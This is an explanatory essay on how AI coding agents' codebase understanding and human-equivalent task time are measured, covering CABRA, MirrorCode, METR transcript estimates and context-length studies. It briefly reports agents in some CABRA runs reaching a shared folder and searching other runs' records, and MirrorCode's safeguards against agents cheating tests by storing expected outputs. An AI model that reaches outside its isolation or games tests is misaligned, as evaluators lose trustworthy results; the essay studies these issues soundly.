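Eight models attempted the tasks without tools. They read the program, reasoned in text and wrote out the whole corrected version. Six agents worked in GitHub Copilot's command-line scaffold, where they could search, run and edit the code. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were tested both ways.

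### With and without tools

The models without tools did worse as the programs grew, whichever of the four numbers increased. The agents stayed near perfect as the first three increased. They did worse only with 200 extra instructions, and Claude Opus 4.7 still did well there. Tools mattered more than the choice of model. On the largest programs, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools beat the much stronger GPT-5.5 without them, except when the programs were made harder with extra instructions.

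The comparison is a little unfair to the models without tools. They had to reproduce the entire program, including the functions they were supposed to leave alone, so some of their errors may have been copying mistakes. The agents could also test their work and try again.

Even so, the result shows how easily a large codebase can look harder than it is. An agent can find unused functions by writing a short script that traces the calls, and the same script works for five functions or 200. As with METR's needle in a haystack, more text adds work but doesn't require a longer chain of reasoning. An agent that passes has shown that it knows how to find unused functions, but it doesn't need to understand what the functions do. The same is true of a developer who asks her editor to list every use of a function.

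### What agents spend their effort on

Balepur and colleagues then used a small language model to sort the agents' tool calls by purpose. Editing made up 36% of the calls, reading 22%, analysis 14%, text search 11% and testing 8%. Analysis includes scripts that trace calls or check what a function returns. The researchers count reading and analysis together as "understanding", partly because most of these calls came before the agent's first edit (69% of reading calls and 56% of analysis calls).

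As the tasks grew, agents used more tokens on reading and analysis in three of the four cases. They used more on editing only when they had more instructions to follow. In two extra tasks, copying longer comments and renaming more variables, agents edited more but read little more, and their accuracy held steady. The amount of editing alone therefore doesn't seem to make agents fail.

To see whether this holds for real code, the researchers looked at published runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. They compared how well different features of a run predict whether it succeeded:

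| Feature of the run | Correlation with success (r) | Improvement in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reading and analysis calls | −0.200 | 184 |
| Tokens spent on all tool calls | −0.178 | 224 |
| Tokens spent on editing | −0.177 | 115 |
| Lines edited | −0.159 | 85 |
| Number of all tool calls | −0.157 | 171 |

The correlations are negative because agents did more of everything in runs that failed. The last column comes from a separate analysis that accounts for some models being better than others. It measures how much each feature improves the prediction once the model is known, and higher is better.

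The amount of reading and analysis an agent does predicts failure slightly better than the number of lines it edits, but both are poor predictors. By squared correlation, reading and analysis account for 4% of the variation in success, and lines edited account for 2.5%. Controlling for differences between models widens this gap, but the total number of tokens predicts failure better than either measure. This suggests a simpler explanation, that agents do more of everything when a task is going badly. An agent that can't find a bug will keep reading, so the reading may be a result of the difficulty and weak evidence about its cause.

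The benchmark's time labels don't separate understanding from editing either. On tasks that reviewers expected to take people longer, agents read, analysed, tested and edited more.

### Merging two classes by hand

Balepur and colleagues therefore designed a task in which understanding should get harder much faster than editing. The agent gets two classes that do nearly the same calculation and has to move everything they share into a common parent class, leaving only the real differences in the original two.

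In a small version made up for illustration, each class takes two inputs. Class A calls them `a` and `b`, in that order, and class B calls them `b` and `a`.

| Step | Class A | Class B | Class B in class A's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `c = 2*a + b` | `d = a + 2*b` | `c = b + 2*a` |
| 2 | `d = 3*c` | `c = d + d + d` | `d = c + c + c` |
| 3 | `e = d - b` | `e = c + a` | `e = d + b` |
| 4 | `return e + a` | `return b + e` | `return a + e` |

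Only step 3 makes the two classes compute different results, because class A subtracts the second input and class B adds it. With inputs of 1 and 2, class A returns 11 and class B returns 15. The other steps are written differently in each class but are equivalent, and the last column makes them easier to compare. Steps 1 and 4 swap the order of an addition, and step 2 writes a multiplication as repeated addition.

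The best solution puts steps 1, 2 and 4 in the parent class, which calls a helper function for step 3. Class A's helper subtracts and class B's adds, so each class keeps one line.

An agent could try to avoid the reasoning by running both classes and pairing up variables with equal values. That works for steps 1 and 2, where both classes get 4 and then 12. But step 3 gives 10 in one class and 14 in the other, and results that depend on it will usually differ too. Step 4 would then look like a second difference, even though its logic is the same in both classes.

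The number of lines to edit grows in proportion to class size, while the number of possible pairs of lines grows with the square of class size. Going from four lines per class to 200 means about 50 times as much editing but up to 2,500 times as many comparisons.

In the real test, classes had between 5 and 200 lines, and agents were less accurate on longer ones. Their analysis calls rose sharply with class length, while their editing increased far less. Accuracy also fell when the classes had three or five real differences instead of one. Keeping the original variable names helped most and improved every agent's results. This suggests that agents rely heavily on names to work out what code does, as people often do.

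### Is understanding really the bottleneck?

The class-merging task is better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the difficulty themselves. But it is less clear what the agents were failing at. Their solutions still behaved correctly in over 90% of cases, and the agents usually failed because they left too many lines in the separate classes. An agent that moved nothing would also preserve the behaviour and fail.

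An agent might leave a line behind because it failed to understand that two expressions were equivalent. It might also have stopped looking once it had a version that worked. Older agents in METR's tests often stopped too early. Accuracy was much higher when the researchers told agents that only one line differed. That hint makes the search easier, but the agent can also tell from it when it hasn't finished. However, the sharp rise in analysis calls suggests that CABRA's agents kept trying, so giving up early is probably not the whole explanation.

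The code is also unlike anything a developer would write, because its arithmetic is random and there is no intent to work out. Real code has meaningful names, comments and tests, which make it easier to understand. It also has unwritten rules and distant side effects, which CABRA leaves out. An agent could do badly at merging random formulas and still understand a web shop's code well, or the reverse.

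In CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), a developer describes giving agents real bugs from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The developer expected success to depend mainly on finding the right files, but agents often found them and still failed to connect the changes across files or misjudged how far the problem reached. This is informal evidence from one developer's experiment, but it fits the claim that understanding is a bottleneck.

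All the agents in CABRA used the same scaffold, because the main runs alone cost about $28,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of coding benchmarks, points out that changing one part of an evaluation's setup can shift scores about as much as moving to the next model generation. For example, a scaffold with a symbolic algebra tool might make class merging much easier.

In about 11% of runs, the agent used a folder that other agents could reach, and in a few runs it searched records of other runs. Balepur and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with each agent isolated and got similar results, so this access probably had little effect on the results.

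The age of the models is a bigger concern. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.7, solved nearly all the merging tasks with 50 lines per class and had trouble only with larger classes. Claude Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.7 on Codebase QnA, so newer models would probably do better on these tasks too. The exact size at which agents start to fail is likely to be out of date soon. The finding that they can fail when a task needs little editing may last longer.

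### Is code that is hard for people also hard for models?

Measuring models in human time only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models too. CABRA can't test this, because nobody timed people on it. Other researchers have compared how hard short pieces of code are for people and for models.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) gave models a short Python program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. They then tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using about 300 standard measurements of the code and its inputs, such as length, number of branches and depth of structure. Software engineers have long used measures like these to estimate how hard code is for people.

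The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The standard measures reached only 0.63, even after the researchers kept just the most useful ones. Much of their predictive power came from program length, since models did slightly worse on longer programs. A small neural network that learned directly from the code, input and output reached 0.86, so models' failures follow patterns that the standard measures mostly don't capture.

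Mächtle and colleagues conclude that models understand code differently from people. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the measures are bad at predicting what either models or people find hard, and so can't show whether the two differ. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) notes that Scalabrino and colleagues had tested 121 of these measures on human readers and found that none correlated significantly with understanding.

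Rong and colleagues compared models with human readers, using data from Scalabrino's study, in which 63 students and professionals judged Java snippets and answered questions about them, giving 444 evaluations. Rong and colleagues counted a snippet as understood if the reader got at least half the questions right. They then rated nine models' understanding of the same snippets in four ways. One was to ask the models the same questions. The other three checked whether a model's repeated summaries of a snippet agreed with one another, matched a reference summary, or were accepted by a stronger model acting as judge.

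The best models reached an F1 score of about 72%, which the researchers call partial or moderate agreement. F1 combines two things: how often people had understood the snippets that the model was rated as understanding, and how many of the snippets people understood the model was also rated as understanding. But a high F1 doesn't mean much here. When the researchers compared summaries with a reference, they rated five of the nine models as understanding every snippet. People had understood 57% of them, so this gives:

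F1 = 2 × 0.57 × 1 / (0.57 + 1) = 0.73

A model would get the same score no matter which 57% of the snippets people had understood. AUROC does depend on telling the snippets people understood from the ones they didn't, and the models scored close to 0.5 on it.

The same problem affects the paper's main finding, that models agree most with professional developers. With the reference summaries, seven of the nine models had identical scores within each group of readers. That is what one would expect if the researchers had rated them as understanding everything. The last column, calculated on that assumption, shows how many snippets each group must have understood:

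| Readers | F1 of seven models | Implied share understood |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 59.2% | 42% |
| Master's students | 65.4% | 49% |
| PhD students | 76.9% | 62% |
| Professionals | 86.4% | 76% |

Models may appear to agree with professionals only because professionals understood more of the code. AUROC for professionals rose to between 0.59 and 0.71, depending on the model, which is some evidence of real agreement. But these are the best values across many cut-offs, so they are probably too high.

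Scalabrino's study also recorded how long readers took, but Rong and colleagues used only whether the readers answered correctly. Using the times would test more directly whether code that takes people longer is also harder for models. This test would need weaker models or harder code, because we can't tell which snippets are harder for a model that understands all of them.

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) found more agreement between humans and language models. It used brain recordings from 24 programmers reading short Java snippets. Some snippets contained constructions known to confuse people, such as `3 + V1++`, which uses a variable and changes it in the same expression. The study compared how unexpected each part of the code was to a language model with a brain signal associated with confusion. The two had a moderate correlation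 in the confusing snippets (0.47) and almost none in the clean versions (0.05).

People and models may therefore have trouble with some of the same unusual constructions. But the study used only one model, and it measured how improbable the code was to the model, not whether the model understood it. A model can assign an expression a low probability and still work out correctly what it does.

### What this means for measuring in human time

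None of these comparisons rules out human time as a yardstick. They all use short pieces of code, which people can probably read in minutes, while METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours. Over a narrow range, other differences between tasks can easily hide the effect of human time. For example, if each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, a model that succeeds on 80% of two-minute tasks would succeed on 69% of four-minute tasks, but on only 6% of four-hour tasks.

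CABRA points to a different problem that could also affect long tasks. The human time depends on whether the people being timed have the same tools as the agent and think to use them. Suppose a person needs three minutes to edit each function by hand. Editing five functions takes 15 minutes, and editing 200 takes ten hours. The agents did almost equally well at both sizes, so they would get credit for ten hours of human work on the larger task. But a person who wrote a script might finish either one in half an hour.

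A test that mixes both kinds of task can make this hard to see. For example, half of a set of ten-hour tasks might be repetitive edits, timed as if done by hand, and the other half might require working out how unfamiliar code behaves. An agent that passed all the edits and a tenth of the other tasks would pass 55% overall. Its 50% time horizon would be more than ten hours, even though it failed 90% of the tasks that required understanding the code.

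## When the human time is estimated: MirrorCode and real pull requests

Few evaluators can afford to pay engineers to spend weeks on one test task, and even METR estimates how long most of its longest tasks take people. Claims that AI can do weeks of software work therefore depend on human times estimated by researchers or by another language model.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR and released in June 2026, tests whether an agent can rebuild a working program without seeing its source code. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression and cryptography tools, and bioinformatics software.

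The agent can run the original program with any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. To rebuild a calendar utility, for example, an agent might read about an option that starts the week on Monday, run the original with that option, write code that prints the same grid, and compare the two. It has to do this for every option the tests cover and match the error messages too.

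Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and an agent solves the task only if its version passes all of them. On average, Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected outputs in a table. Scoring happens in a separate environment without the original program, so the agent's version can't call it. When Epoch AI told an agent to try to cheat with the current scaffold, the agent failed.

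At MirrorCode's launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs. By that estimate, the best solve rate nearly doubled in a year. These results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs, so its scores can't be compared with the 56%.

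The Decoder reports that failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. In his newsletter *Import AI 466*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes the developers' finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. The models did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

It is less clear how large a program the models can rebuild. The Decoder says that no model solved any task in the largest category, but Clark quotes the developers as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. Both could be true if the categories don't depend on line counts alone. Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty here because the agent only has to reproduce the program's behaviour. One target program that selects and reorders the columns of a table is listed at 87,000 lines.

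Results on a similar benchmark, ProgramBench, are much worse. *ProgramGym* (2026) reports that, in a minimal scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50.9% of the tests and none of the flagship models fully rebuilt a program. The two benchmarks use different programs and scaffolds, and MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, so its results show what models can do in very long, expensive attempts.

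### Two to 17 weeks for gotree

The best-known result concerns gotree, a set of more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees, written in about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

This attempt failed under the benchmark's own rule because even the best versions missed one of the 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably treats the result as near-perfect, since a person who delivered the same program would probably get credit for doing the job.

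The human time is much less certain. Epoch AI presents it as a belief, and its benchmark page doesn't explain how the developers arrived at the range, or whether it reflects differences between fast and slow engineers or the developers' uncertainty about a typical one. The table shows how much the two ends of the range differ, assuming 40-hour weeks and exactly 40 commands.

| | If a person needs 2 weeks | If a person needs 17 weeks |
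|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 80 | 680 |
| Lines of the original program per hour | 200 | 24 |
| Hours per command | 2 | 17 |
| Human time divided by the model's time | 6 | 49 |

The lower end of the estimate looks optimistic. An engineer would have to produce the equivalent of 200 lines an hour for two weeks while also working out what the program does. However, the new version could be shorter than the original.

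The upper end of the range is 8.5 times the lower end, or about three doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that gap is about a year of progress. The range is still informative, because even two weeks is far more than METR's tasks can measure, but it's too wide to show whether a model has moved from two-week projects to four-week ones.

Even if the hours were exact, they might not describe a single long task in METR's sense. In a comment on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a reader objects that most of the target programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture connecting them, so an agent can build them piece by piece. This fits gotree fairly well. Once a team had agreed on how to store a tree, many of the 40 commands could go to different people, each with a job of 2 to 17 hours. Epoch AI partly answers the objection by pointing out that the agent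 has to devise a structure for the whole program. A team could not easily divide the work of choosing that structure and keeping it consistent, but the estimate doesn't show how many of the weeks that work would take.

### Understanding behaviour without reading the code

MirrorCode tests whether an agent can work out what a program does. This is part of comprehension, but the agent has no existing source code to read and learns the program's behavior from experiments and documentation.

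The difference matters for the questions developers ask about a codebase. Suppose an agent had to rebuild an online shop's billing program. By running the original, it could discover that a refunded order keeps its invoice number, and it could reproduce that behavior without knowing which file contains the rule, what else depends on it, or that the rule exists because of a tax law. Its version could also pass every test with a completely different design.

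The task is also easier than normal maintenance because the agent can run the original whenever it is unsure and get the right answer. A developer who adds a feature has no finished version to consult, and some requirements may be known only to colleagues. In a note on AI and productivity, METR (2026) describes MirrorCode as a specific type of task that may not represent software engineering in general.

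A long run probably involves some reading of existing code, because the agent's own program grows to thousands of lines. The scaffold condenses earlier text when the context window fills up, so the agent may have to reread files it wrote days before. But the agent designed those files itself, and MirrorCode doesn't measure code reading separately.

The agents may also have memorised the original source code, since the target programs are open source and were probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helped.

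The successes without signs of memorisation are stronger evidence than the failures, because well-known programs may be both easier to remember and harder to rebuild. A model could also remember a program's general design without being able to recite its code. Some tasks require a less common language such as Ada, which makes direct copying harder, but a remembered design would still help.

### Estimating the time from transcripts

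Another approach uses a language model to estimate how long someone would have needed, without AI, to do work that people have already done with it. In February 2026, METR published a trial of this method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January.

A model first shortened each transcript, summarising the agent's actions but keeping the code changes. OpenAI's GPT-5 then estimated how long "an experienced software engineer who has full context" would take to produce the successful output. METR told GPT-5 to count zero time for failed or abandoned work and for anything that only matters when someone uses agents, such as setting them up or finding an old session.

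METR measured the time people spent with AI by counting ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A period counted once even if someone was working with several agents. This is only a rough measure of attention, because a developer who spends 20 minutes reading the agent's code without typing may get no time counted, while one short message counts as ten minutes.

The time savings factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the time with AI. METR found factors from about 1.5 to 13, including the uncertainty for each person. The last column below is each person's factor multiplied by their average hours, so it is approximate.

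| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Implied hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 132 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 26 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 20 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 8 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 10 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3 |

Staff member A ran more than two main agents at a time on average and wrote detailed plans so that the agents could work alone for hours. By these estimates, the work from each of his active days would have taken over three ordinary weeks without assistance. He would almost certainly have chosen different work if he had to do it by hand.

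METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated it for eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some errors were larger. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.83 on logarithmic scales.

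This is weak validation. With 34 independent labels, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.68 to 0.91, but labels from so few people are not really independent. The correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, since it would still be 0.83 if the judge doubled every one. And the labels are guesses about work that nobody had repeated without AI, so agreement with them doesn't show that the hours are right.

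The errors probably make the factors too high. The judge gave longer times than people did in most of the 34 cases. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of the day, and all gave lower figures than the judge. If METR's staff overestimated their speedup, as the developers in its first trial did, the judge's figures were even further off.

### Days with more than 24 hours of work

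Epoch AI adapted METR's method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It analysed 7,524 pull requests merged from April 2025 to June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. For each pull request, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce the change, and Epoch AI took the median of their estimates. It gave the models the description, commit messages and a sample of the changed code, but not the conversations between the engineers and their agents.

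Epoch AI then spread the hours for each pull request evenly over the days on which its author had committed changes. If a judge estimated 30 hours and the author had committed on two days, each day got 15 hours. Epoch AI then added up each day's hours across all of a person's pull requests to estimate how much that person worked that day.

| Quarter | Days with recorded work | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
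|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Comparing the first and last quarters is risky, because 2% of 101 days is only two days. The rise after December is better supported. If the estimates are right, by spring 2026 contributors had about 70 days on which they produced more than anyone could have by hand in 24 hours.

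The three judges mostly agreed on which pull requests were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. They agreed much less on the number of hours, and for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In a check of 20 pull requests, giving the judges more time to reason, and then tools to read the files, made little difference. That shows the estimates are stable, but the models could still share a bias.

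Nobody compared these estimates with human ones, and Epoch AI warns that METR's validation doesn't apply to them. If the judges gave half the true time, the headline share of days with at least 24 hours of work in spring 2026 would rise from 8.2% to 25.1%. If they gave twice the true time, a day counted as 24 hours of work would contain only 12, which a determined person can do without AI.

Commit dates are another source of error. An engineer who works for four days and commits everything on the fifth would appear to have done 32 hours of work in one day. This could create a 24-hour day without any help from AI, but it would explain the increase only if engineers had begun committing less often or in larger batches.

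### How well the imagined engineer knows the codebase

Newcomers can take several times as long as maintainers, so the estimates depend on how well the engineer is assumed to know the codebase. METR's judge estimated the time for someone with full context. Epoch AI told its judges to assume an engineer who "ALREADY knows this codebase" and to exclude any time spent learning it, but to include the time needed to understand the code relevant to the change.

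| Source of the human time | Person | Time spent learning the codebase |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Mostly baseliners new to the task | Included, but the tasks need little of it |
| SWE-bench Verified labels | Imagined engineer with a few hours in the codebase | Mostly excluded |
| METR's transcripts | Imagined engineer with full context | Excluded |
| Codex repository | Imagined engineer who knows the codebase | Excluded |
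| MirrorCode | Imagined engineer without AI | No existing source code to learn |

A 24-hour day in the Codex study therefore means 24 hours of an insider's time, whereas a 24-hour time horizon is measured in newcomers' hours.

It is unclear how well the judges followed these instructions. METR suggests that its judge's estimates were high partly because staff specialise in their work and do it faster than a general experienced engineer would. If so, the judge may have imagined someone with less relevant knowledge than METR wanted. A simple test would be to have the same judge estimate times for METR's five internal issues, once for a maintainer and once for a contractor, since METR has real times for both on four of them.

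These studies also can't show how much of the codebase the model understood, because a person and an agent produce the output together. For example, an engineer who knows that a change will break an older version of Codex can warn the agent in one sentence. The judge would then count all the hours needed for the finished change, although the most important understanding came from the engineer.

### Hours replaced and hours saved

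The estimates are also flawed as measures of productivity, because they measure the hours people would need to reproduce what they made with AI (the hours replaced) rather than the hours AI removes from work people would have done anyway (the hours saved).

METR's note compares the two with ratios. Let t₀ and t₁ be the time each task takes without and with AI, and let x₀ and x₁ be how many of each task a person does before and after getting AI. Summing over all tasks:

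speedup on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

speedup on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her day before AI | 4 | 0.8 | 8 hours | 4.8 hours |
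| Her day with AI | 4 | 4 | 24 hours | 8 hours |

The work in her new day would take 24 hours without AI, a speedup of 3 and enough to reach Epoch AI's highest threshold in the table above. On her old work, AI saves her 3.2 hours a day, a speedup of about 1.7. METR assumes the value of her output is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. That value rises by a factor of about 2.2.

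Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the two speedups. The transcript and Codex studies both measure new tasks, so their figures are closer to an upper limit. The assumptions require people to know how much AI speeds them up on each task and to divide their time accordingly, which they don't always do. METR accepts that the order could reverse in practice.

The gap between hours and value is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give the example of one of them building personal apps with Claude Code. Each app might once have taken him months, and he had made essentially none, which suggests they were never worth much to him. They show that for such tasks, the time replaced can overstate the gain in value by any amount.

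METR's transcripts contain plenty of this work. One staff member labelled eight pull requests and would have skipped the equivalent of 3.5 of them without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. In the session with the highest time savings factor, 196, a user sent two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take a human 785 minutes. Someone working by hand might have tried only three of the tools, which would take 102 minutes at the same rate, so most of the 785 minutes would be time replaced but not saved.

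The transcripts also leave out work that people do without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who is four times as fast during four hours of coding but no faster during four hours of meetings, so her overall speedup is 2.5.

This objection applies much more to claims about productivity than to claims about ability. Anyone can download gotree for free, so rebuilding it didn't save anyone 17 weeks, or even two, but the rebuild is still evidence that the model can do the work.

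## What drives the improvement: context length, training and tools

Models' scores on codebase work have risen quickly, but the cause can't be determined from the scores alone. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 answered nearly twice as many of the Codebase QnA questions as Claude Opus 4.6. Between those releases, Anthropic could have changed the model's training, its size and how well it handles long inputs, and it also updates Claude Code regularly.

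To find out what drives the improvement, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the others fixed. Anyone can vary the scaffold or the amount of code in the prompt, but the effect of training is much harder to isolate because outsiders can't retrain a company's model.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects SWE-bench Verified scores for different models and scaffolds. In mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.0%, a gain of 29 points without a fuller scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 63.7% in a closed scaffold reported by the vendor, a gain of 11 points.

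These gains convert very roughly into human time. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, as in the earlier example, the newer model's 29-point gain corresponds to a time horizon five times as long, and the scaffold's 11-point gain corresponds to a horizon 1.7 times as long. Some settings differed between the runs, and models have been exposed to some of this benchmark's answers, so greater skill probably doesn't account for all 29 points.

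### How much of a codebase fits in a context window

*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists the largest context windows by date. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens in 2020, GPT-4 Turbo 128,000 in November 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1 million in February 2024. Two years later, the largest window on the list was only twice that, at 2 million for Grok 4.20. METR's 50% horizon grew about 200-fold between the GPT-4 of November 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some companies caught up meanwhile (Anthropic went from 200,000 tokens to 1 million), but window size alone probably doesn't explain so large an increase.

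Most mature codebases are still too big to fit in a model's context window. Salesforce's *Beyond 100K Tokens* equates 1 million tokens with about 300,000 lines of code, or 3.3 tokens a line. That seems low for real code, so the table also uses ten tokens a line. The table's first row comes from *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Salesforce's test of agents on generated projects.

| Codebase | Lines | Tokens at 3.3 a line | Tokens at 10 a line |
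|---|---|---|---|
| Median project in LoCoBench-Agent | 5,800 | 19,000 | 58,000 |
| Average project in RepoProbe | 380,000 | 1.3 million | 3.8 million |
| Average repository in METR's first developer trial | 1.1 million | 3.7 million | 11 million |
| OpenCV | 1.2 million | 4 million | 12 million |

The window must also hold the instructions, all tool output and the model's reasoning, so the space left for code is smaller than these figures.

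### What happens as the window fills

A model may accept a long input without using it well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest input at which a model still meets a set reliability standard on a particular kind of task. A model might find a single fact among 128,000 tokens but need a much shorter input to make a change that depends on several files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring effective context length by giving a model the same tasks with different amounts of added material and repeating each run to allow for chance.

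LoCoBench-Agent doesn't isolate the effect of context length. Qiu and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8,000 tasks in four size tiers from 10,000 to 1 million tokens. Average comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 in every tier, and they concluded that agents are robust to long contexts. But each tier has its own projects and tasks. By default, agents also start with only a description and a list of files and search for the rest, so a bigger project doesn't necessarily put more code in their context.

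The scores don't measure whether the agents succeeded either. Comprehension is the average of five formulas, which give higher scores for things like consistent naming and imports that point to real files. One formula multiplies the share of the available tools that an agent used by the share of its tool calls that ran without error. An agent that solved every task with four of the eight tools could score at most 0.5 on it. The project sizes are also puzzling. The largest project has 41,000 lines, or 410,000 tokens at ten tokens a line, but the top tier is supposed to start at 500,000 tokens.

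Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of context length. They wrote 114 questions about four large Java projects and asked each one with six amounts of code, from 32,000 to 1,024,000 tokens. The models had no tools. The table shows how often four of the models answered correctly in their own words, as judged by another model. A dash means the model was not tested or the code exceeded its context window.

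| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1,024K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 78.1% | 71.1% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.0% | 57.9% | 73.7% | 61.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% |
| Mistral Large | 74.6% | 77.2% | 73.7% | – | – | – |
| Mistral Small | 70.2% | 64.9% | 57.9% | – | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12 fewer questions right with the most code than with the least. But it got 18 more right at 128,000 tokens than at 64,000, so swings between neighbouring lengths were larger than the overall decline. Mistral Small's score fell steadily as the code got longer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. The format of the questions mattered at least as much as the length. With four answers to choose from, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.1% at both the shortest and the longest length.

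The test may also miss some of the effect of length. Cutting a codebase down to 32,000 tokens could remove code that a question depends on. Adding code would then both help and distract the model. Other questions, such as those about features of particular Java versions, may need little of the project's code.

Long inputs seem to hurt models more at fixing bugs than at answering questions. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a real issue, the files that developers had changed to fix it, and random files from the same project as filler. Each model had one attempt to write the fix, without tools. The table shows the percentage of issues solved at each input length.

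| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |

With 100 issues at each length, Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 24% to 7% is too large to be chance. However, the issues differ at each length. Those at 1 million tokens come from only seven projects, compared with 12 at 32,000, so harder issues could explain part of the drop. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about codebases, the model's score fell only from 75.2% to 69.8%.

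Similar evidence comes from ordinary documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median accuracy loss across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents didn't mention.

Long inputs therefore probably lower accuracy, though by amounts that vary greatly between models and tasks. All these results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled far longer inputs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may do better still.

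### Why an agent that searches needs less in view

An agent can search a codebase for an error message, open the file that produces it, and follow the calls from there, without reading the whole codebase. Only what it opens takes up space in its context window.

Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, tested how much code a model needs once the files to change have been found. He used every task in SWE-bench Verified whose fix changes more than one file, except one with a faulty environment, which left 70 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write each fix without running any code. It was given one of three versions of the files that needed changing.

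| What the model saw | Average tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 |
| The code to edit, plus outlines of the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 |
| Only the code to edit | 6,876 | 25 of 70 |

Showing more of the files didn't help. The gap between the first and last rows could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When Sam-Bodden repeated the last version unchanged, the model solved 23 tasks instead of 25, and six tasks switched between solved and unsolved. The shorter versions also had an unfair advantage because they showed the model where to make the edit.

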